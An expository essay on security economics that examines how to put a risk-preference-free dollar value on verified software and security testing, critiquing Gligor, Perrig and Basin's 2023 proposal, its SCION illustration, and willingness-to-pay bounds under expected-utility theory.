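# Valuing security testing without knowing the decision-maker's risk preferences

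## Why the value of a security test seems to depend on the buyer's attitude to risk

Security economics studies what protection against attacks on computer systems is worth, and to whom. It treats spending on security as a purchase under uncertainty, in which an organisation pays now for a proof, a test or a safer component to improve its chance of avoiding a loss that may never come. In the standard theory, the value of that improvement depends on how likely the loss is, how large it is, and how much the buyer dislikes risk. Software developers can learn a good deal about their software's flaws but almost nothing about the buyer's dislike of risk. In *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security* (2023), Gligor, Perrig and Basin challenged their field to find a lower limit, independent of that dislike, on the value of proven software.

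### Breaches, proofs and tests

The defender is the organisation that uses a system and bears the loss if something goes wrong. The producer is the organisation that builds and sells the system. A breach happens when an attacker gets past the system's protections and does something the defender never allowed, such as copying customer records or locking files for ransom. The expected loss is the defender's cost of recovering from the breach multiplied by the probability that it happens. Gligor and colleagues start from the usual rule of thumb that a rational defender buys prevention when it costs no more than the expected loss it avoids.

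Producers have two main ways of checking whether a program is secure. One is verification, a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property under stated assumptions. The property might be that no input can make the program write outside its own memory, and the assumptions usually cover the hardware and the tools that turn source code into machine instructions. A proof covers every input, but it takes a lot of work. In 2023, Gligor and colleagues could identify only a few experimental systems with security proofs at the level of source code, all under 50,000 lines.

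Testing means running or attacking a system to learn how it fails. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt shows much less, because no one can try everything. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to finish. Gligor and colleagues conclude that penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to look for ways in, has only ever offered little assurance. It's fair to say that such testing can't guarantee security, but their conclusion is too harsh about its value as evidence, since a failed attack by competent people can still change what a sensible manager believes.

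### Attack classes and the two catalogues

An attack class is a set of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness and that a producer can rule out together. For example, suppose a web shop looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor can then type a fragment of a command instead of a name, and the database will execute it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. An attacker can choose from countless fragments, but the producer can stop them all with one repair, by keeping typed text strictly separate from commands.

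Another class exploits the out-of-bounds write, in which a program stores data past the end of the memory reserved for it, letting an attacker overwrite something important. Some programming languages make this mistake impossible or nearly so, and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (2024) urged manufacturers to adopt them, saying they prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities. SQL injection and the out-of-bounds write are both still common, ranking second and fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

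MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the two public catalogues that later arguments about value rely on. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, lists kinds of mistake. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials, where a developer writes a password into the source code and administrators cannot change it. The October 2026 edition lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, lists individual flaws. If someone discloses that a particular router has a hard-coded password, the flaw gets its own CVE record, which can list CWE-798 as the kind of mistake behind it.

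The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a record as a common label that lets people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same problem. Most recent records also include a severity score between 0 and 10. The score is not in dollars, so anyone who wants to value protection in dollars has to get the dollar figures from another source.

The CVE list also covers only flaws that someone has found and published, and the pace of finding them has risen abruptly. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI built from the records, has 3,009 new entries for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026. Epoch AI connects the rise with AI models that can search for flaws by themselves. Most of those flaws were presumably there before anyone listed them, so a rise in CVE records doesn't mean that software has become less secure by the same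 amount.

### Two managers, one risk

Two managers each run a system with a 10% chance this year of a breach that would cost $1 million. A supplier offers to eliminate the risk. The expected loss is $100,000, and one manager will pay at most that, while the other will pay $150,000. They agree on the probability and the damage, and neither has miscalculated, so further facts about the software would not bring their offers together.

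Economists describe the difference with a utility function, which assigns a number u(w) to each level of wealth w so that a person choosing between gambles picks the one with the highest average utility. The manager who offers $100,000 is risk-neutral. This manager's utility function is a straight line, so every dollar counts equally and only averages matter. The manager who offers $150,000 is risk-averse, which means preferring a certain loss to a gamble with the same expected loss. This manager's utility function is concave, meaning that it rises more slowly as wealth grows, so losing a dollar reduces utility more when the manager has less money.

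Willingness to pay is the largest sum P that a manager would give up to be rid of the risk. At that sum, paying and gambling are equally good:

u(w − P) = 0.9 × u(w) + 0.1 × u(w − $1,000,000)

With a straight-line utility function, a firm would pay $100,000 to avoid the gamble, whatever its wealth. With a concave function, the amount also depends on wealth. The logarithm is a common textbook choice. Under it, a firm worth $1.6 million, which would have $600,000 left after a breach, would pay about $149,500. A firm worth $100 million would pay about $100,450 under the same function. An outsider who wants to predict the offer therefore needs to know both the shape of the manager's utility function and the level of wealth at which the manager is deciding.

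### The producer's difficulty

This is a problem for the producer, who has to decide what to verify long before customers arrive, but not for a manager buying for one firm.

Suppose a proof that removes the risk would cost $12 million, and the producer expects a hundred customers, all facing the gamble just described. At a price of $100,000 all of them buy, but the producer takes in only $10 million and so loses $2 million. At $150,000 only the risk-averse customers buy, and the producer breaks even if there are at least 80 of them. Whether the proof is a good investment therefore depends on how many customers will be risk-averse in a market that does not exist yet.

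Real markets are larger and more mixed. Gligor and colleagues consider commodity software, the kind that tens of thousands of companies use for around ten years. Its developers usually cannot foresee either the buyers' preferences or the setting in which the software will run. The setting matters in its own right. Port and Wilf (2017), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Measuring Security*, compare a CubeSat, a small and fairly cheap satellite, with a large and expensive one for earth science. The same free operating system might be secure enough for the CubeSat but not for the larger satellite, where a successful attack would destroy much more. A producer can roughly estimate the stakes from industry surveys of what breaches cost, but a buyer's attitude to risk is much harder to find out.

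### Asking the buyer

Decision analysts can learn a decision-maker's attitude to risk by eliciting a utility function, which means offering the decision-maker a series of choices and fitting a curve to the answers. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, do this for a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender also models the attacker's choices, allowing for uncertainty about what the attacker wants. Here the attacker is a competitor who might flood the firm's website with traffic, and the firm is choosing among 40 combinations of safeguards, each with or without insurance.

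The analysts set the best outcome at no loss and the worst at a loss of €7 million. They then asked the firm what chance of losing €7 million, and otherwise losing nothing, would be as bad as losing €2.66 million for certain. The firm said roughly 50%. That was enough to fix the firm's utility curve, which the analysts could use to rank every combination. The top-ranked combination included a firewall, a fire-detection system, the largest available protection against floods of traffic, and comprehensive insurance.

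The case also shows that the procedure is easy to get wrong. Rios Insua and colleagues call the firm risk-averse, but its answer and the curve in the paper both imply that it is risk-seeking. The firm considers an even chance of losing €7 million just as bad as a certain loss of €2.66 million. It would therefore rather take the gamble than pay €3 million, even though the gamble's expected loss is €3.5 million. For a 10% chance of losing €7 million, where the expected loss is €700,000, the firm would pay about €457,000 to remove the risk on the printed curve, but about €1.11 million on a curve that bends equally sharply in the risk-averse direction.

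A single firm can manage this problem because its analysts can go back and ask again. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires more analysis than standard methods, but think it is worth the effort when the stakes are high. A producer of commodity software cannot use this approach, because it would have to interview thousands of firms, including many that have not yet decided to buy and some that do not yet exist. The firms it could reach would have a motive to understate their aversion to risk if they suspected that their answers would set the price. Even with perfect answers, the producer would face an awkward choice, because it proves a component once for all buyers and cannot prove it more thoroughly for those who are more risk-averse.

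### Removing a risk and learning about it

So far the managers have been paying to eliminate a risk. A security test by itself gives them only knowledge, because the software doesn't change until someone repairs the flaws the test finds.

Port and Wilf, whose work grew out of securing space-mission systems, distinguish interventions from investigations. An intervention reduces the likelihood or size of a loss, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. An investigation, such as an audit or a vulnerability scan, reduces uncertainty about the loss. In their example, a manager must either release a system or hold it back for more work. Releasing a system that then suffers a serious breach costs between $1 million and $2.5 million. Holding back a system that would have been fine wastes between $100,000 and $300,000. Holding back one that still suffers a breach, though a milder one,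 costs between $200,000 and $700,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, releasing the system is cheaper on average if the chance of avoiding a serious breach exceeds about 87%.

The manager in the example believes only that this chance is between 75% and 100%, and the tipping point lies within that range. Better information could therefore change the decision, and Port and Wilf estimate that it might be worth paying up to $188,000 to reduce the danger of choosing wrongly. If the manager already knew that the chance was at least 95%, further investigation would be worth practically nothing. The same would be true if the manager knew it was below 50%, because they would hold the system back whatever the next scan found.

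An intervention is valuable because it averts losses, whereas an investigation is valuable because it might change decisions. There is no reason to expect risk aversion to affect both values in the same way, and a limit on one is not necessarily a limit on the other.

Verification can remove a risk or only provide information, though the bill might look the same for both. A defender removes a risk by replacing an unproven component with a proven one. If it instead receives a proof about software it already runs, without changing the code, it learns something reassuring but the chance of a breach stays the same.

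### What a preference-free bound would be for

A preference-free bound is a limit on value that holds for every decision-maker in a stated class, whatever their attitude to risk. In the example of the two managers, the natural candidate is the expected loss of $100,000, since both would pay at least that much. The Spanish firm, going by its own answer, would refuse to pay the expected loss, so a floor at that level could cover risk-neutral and risk-averse buyers but not that firm. How far the floor extends, even among cautious buyers, is a question for the theory of willingness to pay.

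The most obvious use is pricing. A producer who knew that every buyer in the class valued a proof at $100,000 or more could charge that sum without interviewing anyone. The producer would give up whatever extra the more risk-averse buyers might have paid, but would not lose a sale in that class by overestimating a buyer's aversion to risk.

The bound would also help a producer choose which components to verify. Verifying a whole commercial product is usually infeasible, so Gligor and colleagues favour selective high assurance, which means isolating and verifying only a few small, security-critical components. If the lower bound on a component's value, summed over the expected buyers, exceeds the cost of the proof, the producer can go ahead without knowing the buyers' attitudes to risk. If the sum is less than the cost, the proof may still be worthwhile, because the true value may be well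 above the bound. Ranking components by this bound alone could also mislead the producer, because a component with a smaller bound may be worth more to its eventual buyers.

Engineers who want money for formal proofs have to persuade their own managers, who have shipped unproven software successfully for years. Gligor and colleagues want to express the value of a proof in terms that businesses already use, such as the cost of recovering from the breaches it would have prevented, and they hope the resulting figure will convince sceptics. A sceptic can dismiss a figure based on someone's fear of loss by saying that the engineers are more easily frightened than the customers. To reject a figure based only on the software and the attacks it withstands, the sceptic would have to dispute the attacks or the costs.

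## A proposal to price verified software by the attacks it withstands

Most of the 2023 paper is a business case for proof. Gligor, Perrig and Basin argue that a producer can recover the cost of verifying a few components, and that defenders have no other way to make breaches rare enough. In the last pages, they call for a value that doesn't depend on the defender's attitude to risk and sketch how to calculate one. The sketch relies on assumptions from the business case, so it makes sense to check those first.

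They presented the paper at a workshop in Cambridge on 28 March 2023. The programme, the University of Cambridge's *Twenty-eighth International Workshop on Security Protocols* (2023), lists it a few hours after Ross Anderson and Nicholas Boucher's talk "If it's Provably Secure, It Probably Isn't". The proceedings also contain a 14-page transcript of the discussion, almost as long as the paper, according to the page numbers in dblp's *28th Security Protocols Workshop 2023*.

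### Lampson's rule

The starting point is the rule of thumb about expected loss, which comes from Lampson (2000), in *Computer Security in the Real World*. Butler Lampson, then at Microsoft, wanted to explain why almost every computer system was still easy to attack after thirty years of research. His answer was that security is expensive and a nuisance, and that people had suffered too little damage to pay for much of it. A bank's safe deposit box protects valuables very well, but it is costly and inconvenient, so people use one only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. Written as a formula, his rule is:

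buy protection if: cost of protection ≤ cost of recovery × probability of breach

The rule has no term for risk aversion, so a risk-averse manager might buy at a price that it rejects.

Lampson thought the probability of a breach was usually small, because the police catch enough criminals to deter many others. If recovery costs $2.9 million and the chance of a breach is 1%, the rule justifies spending up to $29,000 on protection, which would pay for only a small part of a proof.

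### Assuming a breach

Gligor and colleagues keep Lampson's rule but set the probability of a breach to 1. They cite the US National Security Agency, which advises organisations to assume that a breach will happen. In slides for a May 2023 talk in Stockholm, they add that nothing deters attackers who work for a state, so defenders cannot count on fear of punishment to keep the probability low. With a probability of 1, the expected loss equals the full cost of recovery, so the defender in the last example should be willing to spend $2.9 million.

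"Assume breach" is good advice for planning. A firm that follows it keeps backups, limits what each employee's account can reach, and rehearses its response. But it is not a measurement of how often breaches happen. The paper's evidence on frequency is a survey in which the typical American enterprise faced 42 attacks a year and suffered three breaches. That average does not mean that every firm was breached, since it would also result if a quarter of firms had twelve breaches each and the rest had none.

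The assumption also understates the problem of risk preferences. If a firm is certain to lose $8.7 million this year, its attitude to risk does not affect what it would pay to avoid the whole loss. That attitude may matter if the loss is only likely or the protection is only partial.

### Small components and cheaper proofs

Software producers have had reasons to avoid formal proof. New software companies need little money to start and face almost no liability, so those that ship features first do best. Large products also grow until nobody can list all the security properties they ought to have, let alone prove them. Proving everything would make a product nearly perfect, which costs more than most buyers think it is worth.

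Gligor and colleagues accept all this for whole products, which they call "giants". Selective high assurance needs proofs only for the components it isolates, which they call "wimps". They think each wimp could have up to about 70,000 lines of code.

Their main evidence that this is affordable is the cost of proof per line:

| Project | Year | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, the small core of an operating system | 2013 | $362 |
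| Ironclad, a set of verified applications | 2014 | $128 |
| A kernel that separates input and output | 2020 | $225 |
| EverCrypt, a cryptographic library | 2020 | under $40 |

Gligor and colleagues call the downward trend unmistakable, though they grant that the systems differ in complexity and the engineers in skill. Four projects this different can't show much of a trend, and the 2020 kernel cost more per line than Ironclad had six years earlier. The fairest comparison is between the two kernels, where the cost fell by 38%. The ninefold fall is from seL4, an operating-system core, to EverCrypt, a library of cryptographic routines.

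### Three components for the price of three breaches

The paper's worked example uses the cheapest proof and the cheapest breach. Industry surveys put the average cost of recovering from a breach at $4.24 million worldwide, and at $2.9 million for firms with the most advanced tools for detecting breaches early. Three breaches a year at the lower figure cost $8.7 million. Verifying three components of 72,500 lines each, at $40 a line, also costs $8.7 million:

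3 × 72,500 × $40 = 3 × $2.9 million = $8.7 million

At $40 a line, a producer can verify exactly 72,500 lines for the cost of one breach, so the example uses the largest component that passes Lampson's rule. That limit is generous, since the verified systems that Gligor and colleagues could identify all had fewer than 50,000 lines.

If every attack in a year hit one of the three verified components and failed, even a single defender would benefit from paying for all the proofs itself, because it would spend $8.7 million once and save that much every year. Normally, though, the producer would pay for the proofs and spread the cost over many customers.

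### When the producer gets its money back

To find how many customers that takes, Gligor and colleagues compare the cost of the proofs with what all the defenders together save. In slightly simplified notation, the quantities are:

- t, the largest number of weaknesses in the whole product that attackers could exploit;
- b, the number of attacks that the verified components stop, which is much smaller than t;
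- m, the number of defenders that use the product;
- n, the number of years they use it;
- V, the one-time cost of verifying at most b components;
- R, the least that one defender spends each year on recovering from b breaches if the product has no verified components;
- ε, the amount by which the proofs lower the probability of a breach.

Without proofs, the defenders spend R × m × n on recovery over the product's life. The paper considers two extreme scenarios. In the favourable one, attackers aim only at verified components, and one defender's first-year savings cover V if V is no greater than R.

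In the unfavourable extreme, attackers turn to the t − b weaknesses that remain and still cause b breaches a year. Gligor and colleagues suppose that the proofs nevertheless lower the probability of a breach from 1 to 1 − ε. The proofs pay for themselves if the remaining recovery costs plus the cost of verification are no more than the original recovery costs:

(1 − ε) × R × m × n + V ≤ R × m × n

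Rearranging gives ε ≥ (V/R)/(mn). Since V is at most R, it is enough for ε to be at least 1/(mn). Gligor and colleagues then set ε equal to b/(t − b), the number of weaknesses removed divided by the number left. The condition becomes b/(t − b) ≥ 1/(mn), and multiplying out gives

t ≤ b(mn + 1)

The paper has "less than" where this has "at most", but the difference affects none of its results.

To illustrate the condition, suppose a product has 1,994 weaknesses, the proofs stop three attacks, and 332 firms use the product for two years. Then ε is 3/1,991, or about 0.15%. Each firm would have spent $17.4 million on recovery, so it saves about $26,200 on average. The producer has to charge each firm about $26,200 extra to cover $8.7 million, so it just breaks even. With 10,000 firms and ten years of use, the extra charge drops to $870 and the average saving rises to about $131,000.

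The weak point is the value of ε. If attackers switch to other weaknesses and still cause three breaches a year, the defenders save nothing. In that extreme case, ε is zero and the producer makes a loss however large the market is. The value b/(t − b) roughly fits attackers who choose a weakness at random and give up if the producer has already removed it, so the formula describes a case between the two extremes.

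### How many customers that takes

To use the formula, a producer needs a value for t. Published surveys omit the number of unrepaired flaws in a named product because that would help attackers. Gligor and colleagues estimate t from a 2022 survey of 634 respondents by the security company Rezilion and the research firm Ponemon Institute.

About 298 respondents, or 47%, said their organisations had left vulnerabilities unrepaired over the past year. The backlog averaged 1.1 million vulnerabilities, of which 54%, or 594,000, remained unrepaired. Dividing 594,000 by 298 and rounding up gives 1,994. Gligor and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on t, because each organisation runs many products and any one product must have fewer flaws.

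They also make a lower estimate. Some organisations had backlogs of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities and had repaired less than half, which leaves at least 50,000. Spread over 200 applications, a figure based on another survey, that makes at least 250 weaknesses in each. With b = 3, the formula gives these break-even markets:

| Weaknesses in the product (t) | Firms needed over 2 years | Firms needed over 7 years |
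|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | 332 | 95 |
| 250 | 42 | 12 |

The largest of these numbers is about 5% of the roughly 6,300 companies listed on US stock exchanges, and commodity software often has tens of thousands of corporate users.

The lower row is less reassuring than it looks, because a producer needs to know that t is small enough, and 250 is only a minimum. A product with at least 250 weaknesses might have 5,000, and 42 firms might then be far too few.

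The upper row also has a problem. The paper describes the 1.1 million vulnerabilities as an average, which suggests a figure for each organisation, but then divides it among all 298 as if it were their total. If it is for each organisation, 200 applications apiece would give a t of 2,970, and the producer would need 495 firms over two years, or 142 over seven. That is still a small market, so the conclusion holds, although it would fail if attackers simply moved on to another weakness.

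### How rare breaches would have to be

A product can be profitable without being necessary, so Gligor and colleagues try to show that defenders need verified components by examining the other ways to reduce the expected loss. A defender can lower either the cost of recovery or the probability of a breach.

Good tools reduce the recovery cost to $2.9 million, and insurance can cover much of the rest. In 2021, the highest premiums for technology-heavy industries were just under $2,500 a year for each $1 million of cover. At that rate, insuring against three breaches of $2.9 million each would cost about $21,750 a year.

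Gligor and colleagues argue that most large firms cannot get cyber insurance. American cyber-insurance premiums came to about $3.2 billion in 2021, enough to pay for 1,103 breaches at $2.9 million each. At three breaches per firm, that covers fewer than 400 of the 6,300 listed companies. Even if the market grew by 18.2% a year for a decade, it would cover only 37% of those companies. Insurers also refuse to pay for some breaches, including attacks by insiders, acts of war, and attacks that exploit known flaws the firm failed to repair.

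A firm without insurance, they reason, should make breaches so rare that its expected loss is no more than the premium it would have paid. Dividing the premium by the recovery cost gives the highest acceptable probability:

$21,750 ÷ $8,700,000 = 0.0025

The size of the loss cancels out, so the limit is the insurer's rate, $2,500 per $1 million, and would be the same for a firm with one breach a year or ten.

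That rate is hard to reconcile with a breach probability of 1. An insurer that charges $2,500 for $1 million of cover loses money if more than one policy in 400 pays out in full each year. If every firm were certain to claim $8.7 million, the premium would have to be at least $8.7 million. At the quoted rate, that much cover costs $21,750, so $3.2 billion in premiums represents about 147,000 policies. The calculated shortage comes from assuming that every firm makes three large claims a year while using a premium that only makes sense if such claims are rare. The exclusions are better evidence that many firms can't insure themselves fully.

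### A 400-fold cut

Without proofs, the defender can try to reach a breach probability of 0.0025 through deterrence or ordinary security work such as penetration testing. Deterrence depends on identifying attackers, which is expensive, and many of them live in countries that won't extradite them. Gligor and colleagues use the smaller of the two breach probabilities that these methods achieve. They don't multiply the two, because the methods are not independent.

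To show how much either method would have to reduce the chance of a breach, the paper divides the survey's rate of three breaches in 42 attacks, or 0.0714, by 0.0025. It describes the resulting 28-fold cut as highly improbable. But 0.0714 is the chance that a single attack succeeds, while 0.0025 is a limit for a whole year. The yearly probability has to fall from the assumed 1 to 0.0025, a 400-fold cut. Calculating per attack gives the same figure. With 42 attacks a year and $2.9 million per breach, the expected loss stays within $21,750 only if each attack has at most about a 0.00018 chance of success, and 0.0714 is 400 times that.

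The correction helps their argument against ordinary methods. They conclude that deterrence and ordinary security work could not achieve even the 2.85-fold cut they calculate for premiums ten times higher. That is hard to believe, since a firm with poor habits could probably achieve it by fixing known flaws promptly. The correct figure is 40-fold, which would be much harder to achieve.

It is also an obstacle for selective verification. With 1,994 weaknesses, three proofs lower the probability in the break-even formula from 1 to about 0.9985. That may be enough for the producer, who can add up tiny savings over many customers, but the defender needs 0.0025. The proofs achieve this only in the favourable extreme where all attacks hit verified components. In their slides, Gligor and colleagues apply the limit to breaches of the selected source code. This version of the claim is more plausible,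 but the defender can still lose just as much through the rest of the product.

### The challenge

In the paper, this limit reflects the defender's attitude to risk. Defenders who want breaches to be rarer will demand more proof. A producer who doesn't know its customers can't tell how much proof would satisfy them.

Gligor and colleagues therefore ask for "a value that depends only on the commodity software components and attacks they withstand". They suggest that this value might depend on a component's size, complexity, exposed interfaces, and attack surface, meaning the parts an attacker can reach. The value would cover only resistance to penetration, so they regard it as a lower bound on what all high-assurance methods are worth for the component's security.

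The slides include a step missing from the paper. Under what Gligor and colleagues call the hypothesis of formal methods, a proof means that the code has no vulnerability of the relevant kind, so the probability of a breach through such a vulnerability is zero. Because zero is below every defender's limit, a manager who tolerates a 1% chance and one who tolerates only 0.01% can both accept the same proof, and the producer doesn't need to know either manager's limit.

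The slides also give a weaker version, in which the probability is merely below the limit and close to zero. This version still depends on preferences, because a residual probability of 0.1% would satisfy the more tolerant manager but not the stricter one. Even a proof that satisfies both managers may be worth different amounts to them, so setting one dollar value for everyone requires a further argument about willingness to pay.

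### The plan for SCION

Gligor and colleagues propose to find such a figure for SCION, a redesign of how networks pass data to one another. On the ordinary internet, routers use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to learn where to send data. In SCION, the sender chooses a path that the networks along it have authorised. Each packet of data carries its path, along with cryptographic codes that the routers check. *Protocols to Code* (Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14 major internet providers offer SCION and that Swiss banks use it to settle payments with one another.

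SCION suits the purpose because it has proofs about its code as well as its design, and because it is large and faces the open internet. The plan has three tasks:

1. Search the CVE and CWE catalogues automatically for flaws in the communication services of the ordinary internet. These include BGP, the system that translates names into network addresses, and the system that keeps computers' clocks in step. CVE had more than 200,000 entries at the time.
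2. Examine those flaws to find which exploits SCION's verified design and code would defeat.
3. Find the average cost of recovering from the breaches that those exploits cause on the ordinary internet, or use the lowest reported cost to make the argument stronger.

Suppose the first two tasks turned up ten different breaches that SCION would have prevented. At $2.9 million each, the total would be $29 million. Gligor and colleagues describe this total as the opportunity loss from not using the verified design and code, and therefore as a minimum value for the methods behind them.

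None of the tasks involves estimating how often each breach happens. A CVE record shows that a flaw exists, but many flaws never lead to a breach that costs anyone money. The assumption that breaches are certain hides this gap. Without that assumption, the researchers would also need a probability for each exploit before they could add up the costs.

### Which attacks the proofs cover

The second task depends on what the proofs establish. SCION has a data plane, which forwards packets, and a control plane, which finds paths and distributes them to networks. *SCION is secure, and provably so!* (Roos, Müller and Basin, 2024) explains that the proofs so far cover the data plane and the router software that implements it.

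Pereira and colleagues proved that the design sends packets only along authorised paths and never across the same link twice. They also proved that no network carries traffic between two of its own providers, which would cost it money and earn it nothing. These proofs hold even if attackers inject packets anywhere and know the secret keys of some networks. They proved that the router's code follows the design, cannot crash, and cannot read or write memory out of bounds, among other things. All this assumes that the control plane, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.

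A CVE record for an out-of-bounds write in an ordinary router's forwarding code would therefore be a good candidate for the second task. A flaw that lets a network announce false routes through BGP would not, because it concerns how networks learn paths. SCION handles that in its control plane, which had not yet been verified when a later version of *Protocols to Code* appeared (Pereira et al., 2025). SCION's design may well stop many such attacks, but the researchers could not attribute that protection to verification.

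Even within the data plane, a comparison between SCION and the ordinary internet measures the combined effect of the new design and the proof that the design and code do what they should. If the cryptographic checks in an unverified SCION router would already have stopped an attack, that saving comes from the design. To isolate the value of the proof, the researchers would have to compare verified SCION with the same system before verification.

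There is some evidence for that comparison. Pereira and colleagues found five attacks on the protocol while working on the proofs, including a critical one that let a malicious sender make up any path. The later version of the paper reports fourteen previously unknown problems in the router's code. One would have let an attacker craft a packet that the router kept sending back into its own network, which could have disabled the network. Reviews, ordinary tests and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, had missed the code problems. The cost of the breaches these flaws would have caused is a better measure of what verification added than the cost of everything that goes wrong with BGP.

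### What the SCION proofs cost

The price of $40 a line can also be checked against the work on the router. The router has 4,700 lines of code, and *Protocols to Code* puts the work of annotating and verifying them at roughly 2.7 person-years, excluding improvements to the verification tool. At $300,000 per person-year, the rate Gligor and colleagues use for the 2020 kernel, that comes to $810,000, or about $172 a line. The mathematical models of the protocol took another two to three person-years. Including them raises the cost to between $300 and $365 a line, about the same as for seL4.

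At $172 a line, the three components in the worked example would cost about $37.5 million instead of $8.7 million. A single defender would need more than four years to recover this, even if every attack hit a verified component. With 1,994 weaknesses, the producer would need about 409 firms in its market instead of 95 to break even over seven years, which is still a modest number. The router may have been unusually expensive to verify because the team had to work with existing code that other engineers had written for speed. Code written with a proof in mind could cost less.

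The other side of the comparison is missing because neither the paper nor the slides contain a dollar figure for SCION. Gligor and colleagues conclude that they have shown it is possible to determine a useful lower bound, but they only outline the calculation. The abstract of *Beyond "Zero Trust"* (2023), a talk at the European security conference ESORICS, describes the same challenge and illustration, also without a figure. The two versions of the router paper, which Basin and Perrig co-wrote, are about the proofs and contain no price for them.

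The slides describe a larger project with Zhenkai Liang of the National University of Singapore. The researchers planned to use language-processing tools such as ChatGPT to extract details of attacks from news reports and research papers, and to combine them with the public catalogues. A user could then look up the smallest and largest value of a security property, or of stopping a particular set of attacks. The system would also work out whether several properties together counter those attacks, and the minimum cost of countering them.

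## When removing a risk is worth the same to everyone

Whether a producer can put one dollar value on a proof for all its customers depends mainly on how much risk remains after the proof. Every defender puts the same value on eliminating a loss that is certain to happen. If the loss is uncertain, all risk-averse defenders would pay at least some common minimum to eliminate it. But that minimum falls to zero if any chance of the same loss remains.

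Suppose a defender with wealth w faces a loss L with probability p₀, and a proof would lower the probability to p₁. The defender's willingness to pay, d, is the payment that makes the two situations equally good:

p₀ × u(w − L) + (1 − p₀) × u(w) = p₁ × u(w − L − d) + (1 − p₁) × u(w − d)

The left side is the defender's average utility without the proof, and the right side is the average with it. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics of prevention by Courbage, Rey and Treich, uses the same equation. A risk-neutral defender would pay the expected saving, (p₀ − p₁)L.

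The payment appears in both terms on the right because the defender pays whether or not a breach follows. Someone who buys the proof and suffers a breach anyway is worse off than someone who suffers the same breach without buying it.

### Four kinds of reduction

If the loss is certain and the proof eliminates it, the equation reduces to u(w − L) = u(w − d), so d = L. The defender is comparing two certain amounts of money, so they would pay exactly L whatever their attitude to risk.

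If the loss is uncertain and the proof eliminates it, only the left side of the equation is a gamble, with average wealth w − p₀L. A risk-averse defender likes a gamble no more than getting its average for certain (Jensen's inequality). Therefore u(w − d) is at most u(w − p₀L), so d is at least p₀L, the floor that the example of the two managers suggested.

If the loss is certain without the proof and unlikely but still possible with it, a defender who buys the proof exchanges a certain outcome for a risky one, with average wealth w − d − p₁L. The same inequality now gives d ≤ (1 − p₁)L, so no risk-averse defender would pay more than the expected saving.

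If the loss is uncertain both before and after the risk is reduced, the amount worth paying depends on the defender's utility function. But a risk-averse defender would never pay more than (1 − p₁/p₀)L to reduce the probability of a breach from p₀ to p₁. At that price, the defender wastes the money in years when there would have been no breach anyway. In the other years, the defender swaps a certain loss of L for a gamble that loses L on average, including the payment. A risk-averse defender gains in neither case.

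| Probability of loss | Least a risk-averse defender might pay | Most a risk-averse defender might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to zero | L | L |
| p₀ to zero | p₀L | L |
| Certain to p₁ | no floor above zero | (1 − p₁)L |
| p₀ to p₁ | no floor above zero | (1 − p₁/p₀)L |

### A small firm and a large one

In the 2023 proposal, three breaches cause a loss of $8.7 million a year, and the goal is to cut the probability of that loss from 1 to 0.0025. The table below shows how much two firms with logarithmic utility would be willing to pay for this reduction. Like the proposal, it treats the three breaches as a single loss.

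| Wealth | Probability of loss | Expected saving | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% to zero | $8.70 million | $8.70 million |
| $10 million | 50% to zero | $4.35 million | $6.39 million |
| $10 million | 100% to 0.25% | $8.68 million | just under $1.30 million |
| $100 million | 50% to zero | $4.35 million | $4.45 million |
| $100 million | 100% to 0.25% | $8.68 million | $8.68 million |

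The larger firm behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral. For the cut to 0.25%, it would pay only about $1,100 less than the expected saving.

The smaller firm would have $1.3 million left after a breach, so if it paid that much for the proof and was breached anyway, it would have nothing. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so this firm refuses any chance of ending with nothing, even one in 400. It would therefore pay nearly $1.3 million for the proof, but not the full amount.

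Few real managers are so extreme, and the logarithm poorly describes how a firm behaves when it is close to ruin. But the example shows how much a firm's offer can depend on removing the last small chance of a breach. If that chance starts at 50%, this firm would pay just under $1.3 million to cut it to 0.25% and $6.39 million to cut it to zero, so eliminating the last quarter of a percentage point adds about $5.1 million.

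### Why there is no floor when some risk remains

The firm with logarithmic utility still pays a substantial amount. To show that there is no positive amount every risk-averse defender would pay, it is enough to find, for each positive amount, a risk-averse defender who would pay less.

Consider a firm that must keep wealth of at least w − L to hold on to its operating licence. Each dollar below that level matters enormously, while each dollar above it matters very little. Let the firm's utility rise by 1 for each dollar up to w − L, and by a much smaller amount s for each dollar after that. This function is concave, so the firm is risk-averse. Putting it into the equation and solving for d gives:

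d = s(p₀ − p₁)L / (p₁ + (1 − p₁)s)

When s is 1, the function is a straight line and d is the expected saving. If p₁ is above zero, d shrinks towards zero as s does. For the cut from certainty to 0.25%, the firm would pay about $334,000 if s is one ten-thousandth, and about $3,470 if s is one millionth. The expected saving is $8.68 million in both cases.

The firm holds back because a breach alone would leave it exactly at the level it needs, while a breach after buying the proof would push it below that level. If the proof eliminates the risk, no breach can follow the purchase. p₁ is then zero, so s cancels out of the formula and the firm pays p₀L, the floor for eliminating an uncertain loss.

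McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991) used an earlier version of this trick in *Paying to Improve Your Chances* to find when a given amount of spending on better odds could be the best choice for some risk-averse person. Their utility function was more drastic, equal to minus infinity below one level of wealth and flat above another. They also point out that spending more makes the worst possible outcome worse, so a cautious person who spends more is taking a greater risk in that sense.

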